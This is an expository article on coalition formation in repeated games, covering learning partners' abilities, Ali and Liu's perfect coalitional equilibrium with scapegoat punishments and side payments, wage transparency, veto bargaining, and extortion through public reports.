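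But the conflict here is mild, because a single play can achieve all the goals, even though the leader and arm 3 disagree about which matter most. No plan could satisfy both of Guelev's enemies, who each want the other dead. The experiment also doesn't show how often a leader would choose an ally with opposed preferences, because both plans give the leader rank 0 and the number of steps it spends with each arm depends on which plan it happens to follow.

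### What the leader model leaves out

Since every coalition must include the leader, the other players can't join forces against it. Arms 2 and 3 both put $\varphi_2$ on their higher level, but they can't ally to pursue it. Researchers therefore can't use the model to test whether a breakaway group would form without the leader. Yilmaz and colleagues justify the limit of two members by suggesting that each player could represent a united group, such as a team of students working with their supervisor, but this works only if the groups don't split.

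The leader also has to know everyone's preferences to predict which proposals they will accept, and exactly what each joint move will do. The two-player method that Yilmaz and colleagues adapted allows for chance, but their version for more players doesn't, and they list adding it as future work. They demonstrate the algorithm only on this one arrangement of blocks and give no computing times, so it is unclear how well it would work in larger games.

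### Learning what a partner can do

An older approach does not assume that players know each other's abilities. In *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010), agents form teams, carry out a project, divide the income and then regroup. Each agent knows her own ability but has only beliefs about everyone else's. She sees only how her own team's project turns out.

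In their example, a good carpenter must choose between two electricians, agents 2 and 3, each of whom may be good, medium or bad. A successful ambitious project earns 1,000, a successful moderate one earns 500, and a failed project earns nothing.

| | Good | Medium | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's belief about agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Carpenter's belief about agent 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
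| Chance that an ambitious project succeeds | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a moderate project succeeds | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With agent 3, an ambitious project has an expected income of

$$(0.5\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.4+0.2\times 0.1)\times 1000=540,$$

and a moderate one has an expected income of 415. With agent 2, the figures are 430 and 400. If the carpenter would get the same share from either partner, she should start with agent 3 and an ambitious project.

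Suppose it fails. By Bayes' rule, the carpenter multiplies each of her beliefs about agent 3 by the chance of failure for that ability, which gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18. She then divides each result by their sum, 0.46, to get new beliefs of about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. The best project with agent 3 is now a moderate one, worth about 391. An ambitious project with agent 2 is still worth 430, so she switches to agent 2. She switches only because her beliefs about agent 3 have changed, since her aims and the available projects are the same as before.

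An agent who always picks the partner with the highest expected income may never discover that a less familiar one is better. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore include the value of information in the worth of an agreement. If agent $i$ joins coalition $C$ to carry out action $\alpha$ for an agreed share $r_i$ of the income, the agreement is worth

$$Q_i=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid C,\alpha,B_i)\,\big[\,r_iR(s)+\delta V_i(B_i^{s,\alpha})\,\big].$$

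$B_i$ is her current beliefs, $R(s)$ is the income from outcome $s$, and $B_i^{s,\alpha}$ is her beliefs after seeing that outcome. $V_i$ is what she can expect from all later rounds, given those beliefs. It averages over the agreements she might end up with, rather than taking the value of the best one, because she can't make others join her. The leader in Yilmaz and colleagues' work has much more control, since a partner must accept any proposal that passes the test.

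One of the approximate methods in the paper assumes that a single project fully reveals a partner's ability. The carpenter can then work out, before the first project, what she would learn from each electrician. If she tried agent 2, she would have a 0.3 chance of finding a good electrician, worth 800 per ambitious project, and otherwise could go back to agent 3 and expect 540, for an average of 618 per later project. If she tried agent 3, she would have a 0.5 chance of finding a good one, and otherwise could switch to agent 2 and expect 430, for an average of 615. Since she would learn about as much either way, she should still start with agent 3, who is worth 110 more on the first project. Trying agent 2 would be more attractive if agent 3's ability were already well known.

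Under uncertainty, a group's decision to break away also depends on its members' beliefs. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use a version of the core, the weak Bayesian core, in which a group blocks an arrangement if every member expects to earn more in the new group according to her own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong or contradict each other. Two contractors could leave a good team because each overestimates the other, then form a new group that breaks up after its first failure.

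The exact calculation is generally infeasible, partly because each agent has to predict which agreements the others will accept without knowing what they believe. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier have each agent forecast the others' behaviour, and do not model the whole process as a game. They acknowledge that this leaves out strategies that link rounds, such as threats. Their carpenter can leave an electrician who seems incompetent, but she can't keep a good one by threatening never to work with him again if he joins another team.

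## Can future rewards and punishments stop groups from breaking away?

A threat about who will work with whom later can sustain an arrangement that would collapse if the group interacted only once. Ali and Liu show this with an example in which Ann, Bella and Carol choose roommates every month.

### How the roommates settle down

Ann and Bella start out sharing. Each arrangement in the table continues until the tempted pair moves in together. That pair lives together for one month, and then everyone switches to the arrangement in the last column.

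| Arrangement | Payoffs of Ann, Bella, Carol | Tempted pair | Arrangement after a month if that pair blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bella share | 3, 2, 1 | Bella and Carol | Ann and Carol share |
| Ann and Carol share | 2, 1, 3 | Ann and Bella | Bella and Carol share |
| Bella and Carol share | 1, 3, 2 | Ann and Carol | Ann and Bella share |

If Bella stays with Ann, she gets 2 every month. If she moves in with Carol, she gets 3 for one month, but then Carol moves in with Ann and Bella lives alone, getting 1 every month. So she stays if

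$$3(1-\delta)+\delta\le 2,$$

which simplifies to $\delta\ge 1/2$.

The threat works only if Ann and Carol would share afterwards. Ann would prefer to share with Bella, who is now alone and would accept anyone. But if Ann moved in with Bella, she would get 3 for one month and then live alone while Bella and Carol shared. Bella faced the same calculation, and Carol faces it in the last row. Each of them can be punished this way because their preferences form a circle, the same circle that upset every pairing in a single month.

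No other group would break away. The roommate who has her favourite already gets 3, the maximum, so she won't join a blocking group. A roommate who leaves alone gets only 1.

Carol would benefit if Bella left Ann. She would get 2 for a month with Bella and then 3 every month with Ann, so the scheme rewards her for taking part in a block. This does no harm, because she can't move in with Bella unless Bella agrees.

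Future punishments can stop groups from breaking away only if people are patient enough. In any arrangement, some pair would each gain at least 1 this month by moving in together. Future payoffs lie between 1 and 3, so a punishment can lower either person's payoff by at most 2 a month. If $1-\delta>2\delta$, or $\delta<1/3$, no punishment is large enough to deter them. When $\delta$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the scheme in the table fails, though another might work.

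### Perfect coalitional equilibrium

Ali and Liu define a plan $\sigma$ as a rule that names an outcome for every history. That outcome goes ahead unless some coalition blocks it. Let $U_i(h\mid\sigma)$ be player $i$'s discounted payoff if everyone follows $\sigma$ from history $h$ on. Coalition $C$ profitably blocks $\sigma$ at $h$ if it has the power to bring about some $a'\in E_C(\sigma(h))$ such that

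$$(1-\delta)\,v_i(a')+\delta\,U_i\big(h,(a',\{C\})\mid\sigma\big)>U_i(h\mid\sigma)\quad\text{for every } i\in C.$$

The left side is what member $i$ gets from $a'$ today, plus what she gets under $\sigma$ after a history that includes $C$'s block. The right side is what she gets if nobody blocks. A perfect coalitional equilibrium is a plan that no coalition can profitably block at any history, including histories that never arise if everyone follows the plan.

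Since a single player is also a coalition, this condition includes the usual condition for individuals. In games where each player chooses her own action, every perfect coalitional equilibrium is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If $\delta=0$, the condition reduces to the core of the stage game. Repeating any member of that core after every history is a perfect coalitional equilibrium at any discount factor.

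The coalition chooses $a'$ but does not control what follows. From the next period on, everyone goes back to $\sigma$, including the coalition's own members. They may block again later, but only if all of them still want to.

The length of Bella and Carol's agreement therefore matters. A permanent lease would raise Bella's monthly payoff from 2 to 3 and Carol's from 1 to 2, so they would sign it at any discount factor. Under a monthly agreement, Bella expects Carol to leave for Ann, so she stays where she is if she is patient.

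### Why one reluctant member is enough

The roommates' scheme deters a pair from breaking away by making just one of its members unwilling. Ali and Liu generalize this idea. We assume for now that no two players have identical interests, as defined below. Each player's minmax is then the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she makes her best response alone. For each roommate it is 1, the payoff from living alone.

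Ali and Liu prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than her minmax. Feasible payoffs include averages over time. For example, the three roommates could rotate through the three pairings so that each gets 2 on average, although no single arrangement gives all of them 2.

Economists call results of this kind folk theorems, and they had long known the version in which only single players deviate. Allowing groups to deviate as well doesn't shrink the set of payoffs that patient players with different interests can sustain.

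The proof adapts a construction that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published in 1986:

1. The players follow a sequence of outcomes that gives them the intended payoffs.
2. If a coalition blocks, one member becomes the scapegoat. Ali and Liu pick the member with the lowest number, but any fixed rule would do. The players hold her to her minmax for a certain number of periods.
3. They then move to a long-run arrangement that is worse for her than the original one, but still better than her minmax.
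4. If the scapegoat breaks off the punishment by herself, it starts again. If anyone else takes part in a block, one of those others becomes the new scapegoat.

The scapegoat's partners get an amnesty. Punishing them as well is unnecessary, since blocking needs everyone's consent.

Punishing the scapegoat may be costly for the other players, so they need a reason to do it. Let $v^{(i)}$ be the long-run payoffs that follow player $i$'s punishment. The construction chooses them so that

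$$v_j^{(j)}<v_j^{(i)}\quad\text{for all } i\ne j.$$

Each player does worse in the arrangement designed for her than in one designed for someone else, so a patient player would rather accept a lower payoff while punishing others than become the next scapegoat.

The theorem doesn't cover the arrangement in which Ann and Bella share every month, because Carol then gets exactly her minmax and the theorem requires that she get more. That arrangement needs its own scheme, like the one in the table.

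In *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, an earlier version of the work, Ali and Liu (2020) note that Peter DeMarzo used scapegoats in 1992 to prove a similar result for games that end after a fixed number of periods. His equilibrium concept differs from theirs, and for infinite games it gave a similar result only with two players.

### Partners who want exactly the same thing

The scapegoat method needs a way to hurt one member of a coalition more than another. Ali and Liu compare two games to show what happens when no such punishment exists. Player 1 chooses up or down, and player 2 chooses left or right. Here, $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

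| Actions | Identical interests | Slightly different interests |
|---|---|---|
| up, left | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| up, right | 0, 0 | $-\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon$ |
| down, left | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| down, right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With identical interests, the players could get stuck at "down, right" if only individuals could deviate, since neither gains by changing her action alone. But the pair can switch to "up, left" together. Let $\underline{w}$ be the lowest payoff that any perfect coalitional equilibrium gives them (strictly speaking, the greatest lower bound). If they block in the first period, they get 1 today and at least $\underline{w}$ afterwards, because what follows must also be a perfect coalitional equilibrium. They will do so unless their planned payoff is at least $(1-\delta)+\delta\underline{w}$. Applying this to the worst equilibrium gives

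$$\underline{w}\ge(1-\delta)+\delta\underline{w},$$

and therefore $\underline{w}\ge 1$. The only equilibrium is to play "up, left" in every period, however patient the players are.

With slightly different interests, each player has her own lowest payoff, $\underline{w}_1$ or $\underline{w}_2$. A plan with payoffs $(w_1,w_2)$ now has to satisfy only one of two conditions:

$$w_1\ge(1-\delta)+\delta\underline{w}_1\quad\text{or}\quad w_2\ge(1-\delta)+\delta\underline{w}_2.$$

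Even if player 1 would gain from the block, player 2 can refuse to join because she would be the one punished. Ali and Liu's theorem implies that patient players can then end up with payoffs arbitrarily close to 0, even though both would get 1 from "up, left".

It might seem odd that a tiny $\varepsilon$ makes such a large difference. In fact, it does so only if the players are extremely patient. In this game, player 2 never gets less than player 1, and never gets more than $2\varepsilon$ extra. When player 1 is near her lowest payoff, player 2 has to be the one who refuses, so $\underline{w}_1+2\varepsilon\ge(1-\delta)+\delta\underline{w}_2$. When player 2 is near hers, player 1 has to refuse, so $\underline{w}_2\ge(1-\delta)+\delta\underline{w}_1$. Together these give

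$$\underline{w}_1\ge 1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\delta^2}.$$

If one of the lowest payoffs is 1 or more, the bound holds anyway. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.9$, each player is guaranteed at least 0.89. Payoffs near 0 become possible only once $\delta$ is about 0.99, so close allies are still hard to divide at moderate levels of patience.

To state the general result, Ali and Liu say that players $i$ and $j$ have equivalent utilities if $v_j(a)=k\,v_i(a)+c$ for every outcome $a$, where $k>0$ and $c$ are constants. Their payoffs then always rise and fall together. Let $C(i)$ be the group of all players whose utilities are equivalent to $i$'s, including $i$ herself. Her coalitional minmax is the lowest payoff to which she can be held when this whole group responds as well as it can:

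$$\underline{v}_i^{\circ}=\min_{a}\ \max\{\,v_i(b)\;:\;b\in E_{C(i)}(a)\,\},$$

where $a$ is the planned outcome and $b$ is what the group brings about instead.

In the game with identical interests, each player's coalitional minmax is 1, because the pair can always switch to "up, left", but her individual minmax is 0. In the other game nobody has an equivalent partner, so both kinds of minmax are 0.

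The full theorem shows that, at any discount factor, every perfect coalitional equilibrium gives each player at least $\underline{v}_i^{\circ}$. It also shows that, for any feasible payoffs with $v_i>\underline{v}_i^{\circ}$ for every player, a perfect coalitional equilibrium achieves those payoffs if players are patient enough. So if such payoffs exist, sufficiently patient players have a stable plan even when the stage game has an empty core.

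Partners with equivalent utilities can protect themselves without a binding agreement. Their payoffs move together, so we can treat them as a single player. If a plan would hold them below their coalitional minmax, they would gain by playing a best response in every period. Whenever a single player can profit from a long series of deviations, there is some history at which one deviation is already profitable. The group will block the plan at that history. Its members don't need promises about later periods, because they will all want the same thing.

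Players who rank the outcomes in the same order can still be punished separately. Suppose two travellers both like the sea best, then the mountains, then staying at home. Their payoffs are 3, 2 and 0 for the first traveller, and 3, 1 and 0 for the second. Alternating between the sea and home gives each of them about 1.5 on average, while going to the mountains every time gives them 2 and 1. A plan can therefore punish the first traveller by making both alternate, and the second by sending both to the mountains every time.

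### Why symmetric punishments fail

A plan can also give players identical interests by treating them all alike. Ali and Liu's example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Under the grim trigger strategy, both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. A player who defects gets 3 once and then 0, so she does at least as well by cooperating if $3(1-\delta)\le 2$, that is, if $\delta\ge 1/3$. Grim trigger is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

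Cooperation backed by the threat of endless defection isn't a perfect coalitional equilibrium at any discount factor. During the punishment, both players get 0. If they agreed to cooperate for just one period, both would get 2 in that period, and their future could be no worse than the endless defection they already expect. So they would block the punishment, and because both know this, the threat wouldn't deter either of them from defecting.

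The problem affects every plan that requires all players to choose the same action after every history, which Ali and Liu call strongly symmetric. Let $\hat v$ be the highest payoff players can get by all acting alike, and $\underline{x}$ the lowest payoff from any strongly symmetric perfect coalitional equilibrium. As in the game with identical interests, all the players together can always switch to the best symmetric outcome for one period, so $\underline{x}\ge(1-\delta)\hat v+\delta\underline{x}$, which means $\underline{x}\ge\hat v$. The players therefore get $\hat v$ after every history, so future play can't be used to punish them.

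Ali and Liu conclude that a strongly symmetric equilibrium exists only if some symmetric outcome that gives $\hat v$ is in the core of the stage game. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not in the core, because one player gains by defecting. If defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of only 1 instead of 3, mutual cooperation would be in the core and would need no punishments.

Asymmetric punishments can restore cooperation. Suppose a player who defects has to cooperate in the next period while the other defects, and then both go back to cooperating. She gains 1 when she defects and loses 3 a period later, so she is deterred if $1\le 3\delta$, or $\delta\ge 1/3$. Under the same condition she is better off accepting the punishment, because if she refuses, she has to face it in the following period instead. The other player won't agree to cancel the punishment, since it gives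 her 3, the highest payoff in the game.

Two more rules cover joint blocks. If the pair agrees to depart from mutual cooperation, the plan treats whichever player gets a payoff of 3 as a lone defector. If neither player gets 3, or if the pair blocks a punishment, they go back to cooperating. With these rules, the plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium for $\delta\ge 1/3$, the same patience that grim trigger requires when only individuals can deviate.

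### When the same arrangement can simply continue

The roommates' scheme is stationary, meaning the players keep the same arrangement until someone blocks it. The asymmetric plan for the prisoner's dilemma isn't stationary, because a defector has one bad period and then returns to cooperation. Ali and Liu show that if the stage game meets two conditions, stationary plans can achieve every payoff that perfect coalitional equilibria can, at any discount factor.

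One condition is that the set of payoffs is convex, meaning that any average of two possible payoffs is also possible in a single period. A constant arrangement can then replace one that changes over time. Dividing a sum of money satisfies this condition, but choosing roommates doesn't, because no single arrangement gives each of the three roommates a payoff of 2.

The other condition is default-independent power, which means that the payoffs a coalition can get by blocking an outcome don't depend on which outcome it blocks, except that it can always choose to leave that outcome in place. For example, Bella and Carol can move in together no matter who was supposed to share that month. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition, because a defector gets 3 if the other player was supposed to cooperate and 0 if the other player was supposed to defect. When the condition holds, replacing the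 planned outcome doesn't give any coalition new ways to gain.

The 2020 version includes an example that meets both conditions. Three players divide a dollar each period. Player 1 can impose any division with the help of either of the others, but players 2 and 3 can do nothing without player 1. In the core of the stage game, player 1 takes everything. In the repeated game, players 2 and 3 can get half each if any block leads to player 1 taking the whole dollar in every later period. Even if player 1 offers player 2 the entire dollar today, player 2 gets only $1-\delta$ overall, so player 2 refuses when $\delta\ge 1/2$. This punishment can sustain any division that gives players 2 and 3 at least $1-\delta$ each.

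### Repeated majority votes

The result on stationary plans extends earlier work on voting. Many voting problems have no Condorcet winner, which is a policy that no majority would replace with another. Suppose, for example, that any two of three voters can decide how to divide a dollar. Under any division, at least one voter gets some of the money, and the other two can gain by splitting her share between them.

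Bernheim and Slavov (2009), in *A Solution Concept for Majority Rule in Dynamic Settings*, extended the idea to communities that vote repeatedly. Their dynamic Condorcet winner is a policy programme that no majority would gain by departing from once, given how later policies would change in response. They showed that one always exists if the voters are patient enough. The concept doesn't depend on a particular voting procedure, since each dynamic Condorcet winner corresponds to an equilibrium in every game within a large class of majority voting games.

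In repeated voting, dynamic Condorcet winners and perfect coalitional equilibria are the same. Bernheim and Slavov had shown that stationary programmes are sufficient in this setting, but did not work out which payoffs they can sustain. Ali and Liu found that if no two voters have equivalent utilities, patient voters can sustain any feasible payoffs above each voter's minmax. A single voter can't change anything alone, so her minmax is her payoff from the policy she likes least, and this requirement rules out almost no feasible payoffs.

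The results can be very unequal. Suppose the plan gives voter 1 ninety cents of each dollar and voters 2 and 3 five cents each. Voters 2 and 3 could outvote her and take fifty cents each. But suppose everyone expects that after such a revolt, the rebel who took the smaller share (or either one, if the shares were equal) will get nothing from then on, while the other two voters split each dollar. That rebel gets at most fifty cents once, which is a discounted average of at most $0.5(1-\delta)$ per period. If $\delta\ge 0.9$, this is no more than the five cents she already gets. The same rule deters any other majority from breaking the original plan.

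The punishment is also stable. To end it, the excluded voter needs the vote of someone who now gets fifty cents. That person would be excluded next, so even getting the whole dollar once would be worth only $1-\delta$ to her. The two voters who share the dollar can't both get more than fifty cents, and if they block anyway, the one who takes the smaller share is excluded next.

A majority of voters can therefore put up with a bad deal indefinitely, even though they have the votes to overturn it at any time. However, Vartiainen (2014), in *Endogenous agenda formation processes with the one-deviation property*, points out that Bernheim and Slavov's results rely on society being unable to adopt a policy permanently. If voters 2 and 3 could settle the division permanently with one vote, there would be no later vote in which to punish them.

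### Patience, observation and expectations

Ali and Liu's general theorem shows that some level of patience is enough, but doesn't specify the level. The examples require discount factors of 1/3, 1/2, 0.9 and about 0.99. How demanding these are depends on how often the players meet. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the discount factor is about 0.996 for monthly decisions, but only 0.78 for decisions every five years. Voters 2 and 3 would therefore accept their five cents if votes were monthly, but break away if votes were five years apart.

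The theory also assumes that everyone observes which coalition blocked, though less information is often enough. The 2020 version notes that in games where each player chooses her own action, players need only see who departed from the plan and punish one of them. The roommates' scheme requires observing only the living arrangements, because Bella and Carol can't share without both agreeing to it. If all three end up alone, it may be unclear who walked out, but no punishment is needed because whoever did is already worse off. In Vartiainen's related model of voting, later policies depend only on which policies were adopted before, not on who supported them, so voters can use secret ballots. Observation becomes a problem when a player can gain by leaving alone and the result doesn't reveal who left.

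The most questionable assumption is that a breakaway group can't change what everyone expects to happen next. Ali and Liu's players share an understanding of how play will continue, and blocking today doesn't change it. Economists who study renegotiation assume instead that players can jointly replace the plan with another that they all prefer. Both approaches select the efficient outcome in games with identical interests, but they can disagree when interests differ. In the game with slightly different interests, two very patient players may stay stuck near 0 even though both know they could get 1 in every period. They would escape this outcome if a conversation led them both to expect "up, left" from then on.

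Expectations matter for the roommates too. Suppose Bella and Carol move in together and persuade everyone that this arrangement is now permanent. Both are then better off every month than when Ann and Bella shared. The new arrangement is also just as stable as the old one, since it is the last row of the scheme's table. If Carol left for Ann, Carol would end up alone a month later. So Bella stays with Ann because she believes that, after a block, Carol would move in with Ann instead of staying with Bella.

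## Do side payments hold a breakaway group together?

The scapegoat method deters a breakaway group by making one member lose by taking part. If her partners could pay her enough to cover the loss, they might all still gain. Ali and Liu find that such payments protect a group only if outsiders can't see them, and that payments everyone sees make a group easier to split.

The roommates illustrate both cases. Suppose $\delta=0.9$ and the three women can pay each other money, measured in the same units as their payoffs. If Bella leaves Ann to spend a month with Carol and then lives alone, Bella's total falls from 2 to 1.2. Carol's total rises from 1 to 2.9, because she moves in with Ann afterwards. A single payment of 10 changes a total by 1, so if Carol pays Bella 10, Bella ends up with 2.2 and Carol with 1.9. Both gain, so the threat of being left alone no longer deters Bella from leaving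 Ann.

But if Ann sees the payment, the plan can respond to it. Carol pays so much only because she expects to live with Ann later. If Ann and Bella share again after such a large payment, Carol's total is 0.1 instead of 1, so she won't pay. If Carol wants to keep at least 1 this month, she can pay Bella no more than 1, and the old punishment is enough to deter Bella. Bella would get 4 for one month and 1 from then on, a total of 1.3 instead of 2.

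### Payments that everyone sees

Let $T_{ij}\ge 0$ be the amount player $i$ pays player $j$ in a period. Player $i$'s payoff for that period is

$$u_i(a,T)=v_i(a)+\sum_j T_{ji}-\sum_j T_{ij}.$$

Side payments are voluntary, and players cannot commit to them by contract. A group that blocks can change its actions and its payments. Payments can also go to outsiders, and Miller and Watson (2025) find in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* that insiders who renegotiate every period can reward outsiders only through such payments.

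Ali and Liu give an example with one firm and two suppliers. Each period the firm can use up to 10 units of a good, each worth $1 to it. Either supplier can provide all 10 units at no cost, which leaves a surplus of $10 to divide. No group earns anything unless it includes the firm and at least one supplier.

In the one-period core, the firm gets everything. The firm and supplier 1 can produce the full 10 without supplier 2, so they will block any division that gives them less than 10 between them. Supplier 2 must therefore get nothing, and by the same argument, supplier 1 gets nothing either.

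Now suppose the game repeats with $\delta=2/3$, and the plan is to give the firm 4 and each supplier 3. If the firm and supplier 1 break away, they have 10 to share this period. Let $x$ be the part that the firm keeps. What happens next depends on $x$:

- If $x\ge 4$, everyone switches to the one-period core forever. Supplier 1 gets at most 6 today and nothing later, a total of at most $\tfrac13\cdot 6=2$. It would have had 3, so it refuses to join.
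- If $x<4$, everyone ignores the block and returns to the planned division. The firm gets less than 4 today and 4 in every later period, so it refuses.

The same rule applies to the firm and supplier 2. However they share the 10, one partner is worse off and can be identified from the observed payment. The scheme works whenever $6(1-\delta)\le 3$, that is, for $\delta\ge 1/2$.

Under the general theorem, a perfect coalitional equilibrium gives each player at least her individual minmax at any discount factor. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than this. Feasible payoffs now include every way of redistributing the total.

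Side payments remove the protection that even players with identical interests had. In the earlier game where both players get 1 from "up, left" and 0 otherwise, the pair could always secure 1 each. Once one can pay the other, their interests differ, because a payment helps the receiver and hurts the payer. A plan can then include separate punishments for each player, and very patient players can end up with payoffs near 0.

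### Payments under the table

Suppose instead that supplier 2 can see that the firm and supplier 1 have broken away, but not how they shared the money, so the plan can no longer depend on $x$. If every block leads to the one-period core, the firm can give all 10 to supplier 1 today and collect 10 in every later period. The following table compares this offer with two that the others can observe.

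| Offer | Today (firm, supplier 1) | Every later period | Overall | Who refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | |
| Public, firm keeps 6 | 6, 4 | 10, 0 | 8.67, 1.33 | supplier 1 |
| Public, firm keeps 2 | 2, 8 | 4, 3 | 3.33, 4.67 | firm |
| Secret, firm keeps 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 6.67, 3.33 | nobody |

A harsher plan could punish both partners by giving supplier 2 the whole surplus after a block, but the punishment would not last. Once it began, the firm and supplier 1 would have nothing to lose, so they would block again. If it did last, it would deter them, since the pair's combined total would be only 3.33 instead of 7.

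No other plan does better. Let $\underline W$ be the lowest combined payoff that the firm and supplier 1 get in any equilibrium that relies only on public information. By blocking, they get 10 today and at least $\underline W$ afterwards. Outsiders can't react to how they share this, so if the total exceeds what the plan gives them, they can choose a payment that makes both better off. To prevent this, the plan must satisfy

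$$\underline W\ge 10(1-\delta)+\delta\underline W,$$

which means $\underline W\ge 10$. Supplier 2 therefore gets nothing, and the same goes for supplier 1 if the firm can also make secret payments to supplier 2. Only the one-period core survives, however patient the players are.

Ali and Liu generalize this by treating a group that can make secret payments as a single player whose payoff is the members' total. The minmax of such a coalition $C$ is

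$$\underline u_C=\min_a\ \max_{a'\in E_C(a)}\ \sum_{i\in C}v_i(a').$$

This coalitional minmax is the lowest total payoff that the other players can force on the group when the group plays its best response. It is 10 for the firm and either supplier. The earlier coalitional minmax applied only to players whose payoffs always rise and fall together, but this one applies to any group with a secret channel.

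Their theorem for secret payments has two parts. First, at any discount factor, every equilibrium based on public information gives each such group a total of at least $\underline u_C$ and each player at least her individual minmax. Second, patient enough players can sustain any feasible payoffs that strictly exceed all these lower bounds. In the firm's case, no feasible payoffs do, because a pair can't get more than 10. The second part therefore doesn't establish that an equilibrium exists, but repeating the one-period core is still one.

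The guarantee covers the group's total, so an individual member may still get very little. It also requires that members can pay each other without loss. If a bribe of 10 cost 12 to deliver, for example, a group might gain overall but be unable to make every member better off.

### Who gains from public wages?

Job offers are a natural example of payments that outsiders may not see. Ali and Liu apply their results to Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of a labour market. Each firm can hire several workers, but each worker can take only one job at a time. Contracts last one period, and anyone can stay out of the market and get 0. Following Kelso and Crawford, Ali and Liu assume that a firm never drops a worker just because a different worker has become more expensive. This assumption ensures that the one-period core isn't empty.

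If everyone can see past wages, patient firms and workers can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than 0. If only the employer and the employee know the wage, the possible payoffs are exactly those in the one-period core, at any discount factor.

When workers are interchangeable, the core can be found by ranking all the available jobs by the surplus they create, counting both the firm's extra revenue and how much a worker likes the job. With private wages, each worker's payoff in the core lies between the surplus from the last worker hired and the surplus that one more worker would create. A firm would dismiss the last worker if workers got more than this, and a firm with a vacancy would poach someone if they got less.

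For example, consider two markets with four workers each and several competing firms.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus from workers 1 to 4 | 13, 12, 11, 10 | 13, 10, 7, 4 |
| Surplus from a fifth worker, if there were one | 9 | 1 |
| Total surplus | 46 | 34 |
| All workers' payoffs with private wages | 36 to 40 | 4 to 16 |
| All firms' payoffs with private wages | 6 to 10 | 18 to 30 |

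The surplus falls faster in market B. There is less to share, but the firms get a larger total amount because the last worker's low value holds down every worker's pay. Ali and Liu prove that this holds in general when two markets start from the same value for the first worker and the value falls faster in one of them.

Public wages allow a much wider range of outcomes in both markets. Workers in market B could bargain collectively for almost the whole 34. If a firm offered some of them a private deal that benefited both it and them, they would refuse, because accepting would return everyone to low pay in the next period. Workers in market A already get most of the surplus and have little to gain. Firms in that market stand to benefit instead, because they can agree to keep wages low and not poach from each other. A firm that poached would set off a salary war in the next period.

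Workers have more to gain from wage transparency when the value of an extra worker falls quickly as more are hired, and firms have more to gain when it falls slowly. Workers also have much to gain when they outnumber the useful jobs, because with private wages, competition from the unemployed then drives every worker's payoff down to 0. Firms gain from transparency when workers are scarce.

Public wages make both collective bargaining and wage-fixing possible in the same market, and the model doesn't predict which one will emerge. Ali and Liu note, however, that Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson (2023) used a bargaining model in which the parties lack some information about each other and found that transparency disadvantages workers.

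### Negotiations with a veto

Secret payments also restore the power of players who can veto a decision. In the earlier example, player 1 can veto any division of a dollar but needs one partner to approve one. Without secret payments, the threat of returning to the core, where she takes the whole dollar, can protect players 2 and 3.

That threat isn't always enough. Suppose $\delta=0.9$ and the plan gives players 1 and 2 half a dollar each. Player 3 gets nothing, so she loses nothing by helping player 1 take the whole dollar. The plan can punish player 1 instead, by having players 2 and 3 split every later dollar. Player 1 then gets at most 0.1 overall from the block, compared with 0.5 from sticking to the plan. Players 2 and 3 won't help her escape the punishment, because that would give her back permanent control of the dollar.

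With punishments of both kinds, Ali and Liu show exactly which divisions are possible without secret payments. If there is one veto player among $n$ players and $\delta\ge (n-2)/(n-1)$, the possible payoffs are those that give at least $1-\delta$ to every group that can impose a division. With two or more veto players, the same result holds at any discount factor. In the three-player example, players 2 and 3 can each get up to $\delta$, and player 1 may get nothing.

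If players 1 and 2 can pay each other secretly, they get the whole dollar between them and player 3 gets nothing. If players 1 and 3 can also pay each other secretly, each pair must get the whole dollar, which is possible only if player 1 takes it all. More generally, the veto players take everything if the members of every group with just enough members to impose a division can pay each other secretly.

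### When outsiders must rely on reports

In all these examples, outsiders at least know who broke away. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) studies a case in which outsiders see neither the behaviour nor the payment. An employer meets a new worker each period. The worker chooses an effort $e$ at cost $c(e)$, the employer decides how much to pay, and the worker then sends a public message to future workers. The employer's payoff is the effort minus the pay, and the worker's payoff is the pay minus the cost of effort.

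Honest messages support cooperation. Suppose $c(e)=e^2/2$, so the efficient effort is 1 and costs 1/2. The employer pays the worker 1/2 because an unpaid worker will report her, and future workers will then stop working for her. This threat is enough to sustain an effort of 1 if $\delta\ge 1/2$.

Now suppose a worker can commit to a threat before the employer pays. He does no work and threatens to report her for not paying unless she gives him 0.49. She would have paid 0.5 to avoid a bad report, so she pays 0.49. He gets almost the same pay without working. Every worker would do this, so the only equilibrium has no effort and no pay.

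Barron and Guo define a worker's leverage as the loss he can cause his employer by sending a message, which is also the most he can extort. A worker has no reason to make an effort unless it increases his leverage. Barron and Guo get similar results when the worker and employer bargain over the message. The pair then acts much like a small coalition that controls what outsiders learn.

People make such threats in practice. Barron and Guo describe an investigation of Airbnb hosts who switched guests' accommodation at the last minute and wrote scathing reviews of anyone who complained. At a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, in the 1980s, workers got away with absenteeism by threatening to file grievances.

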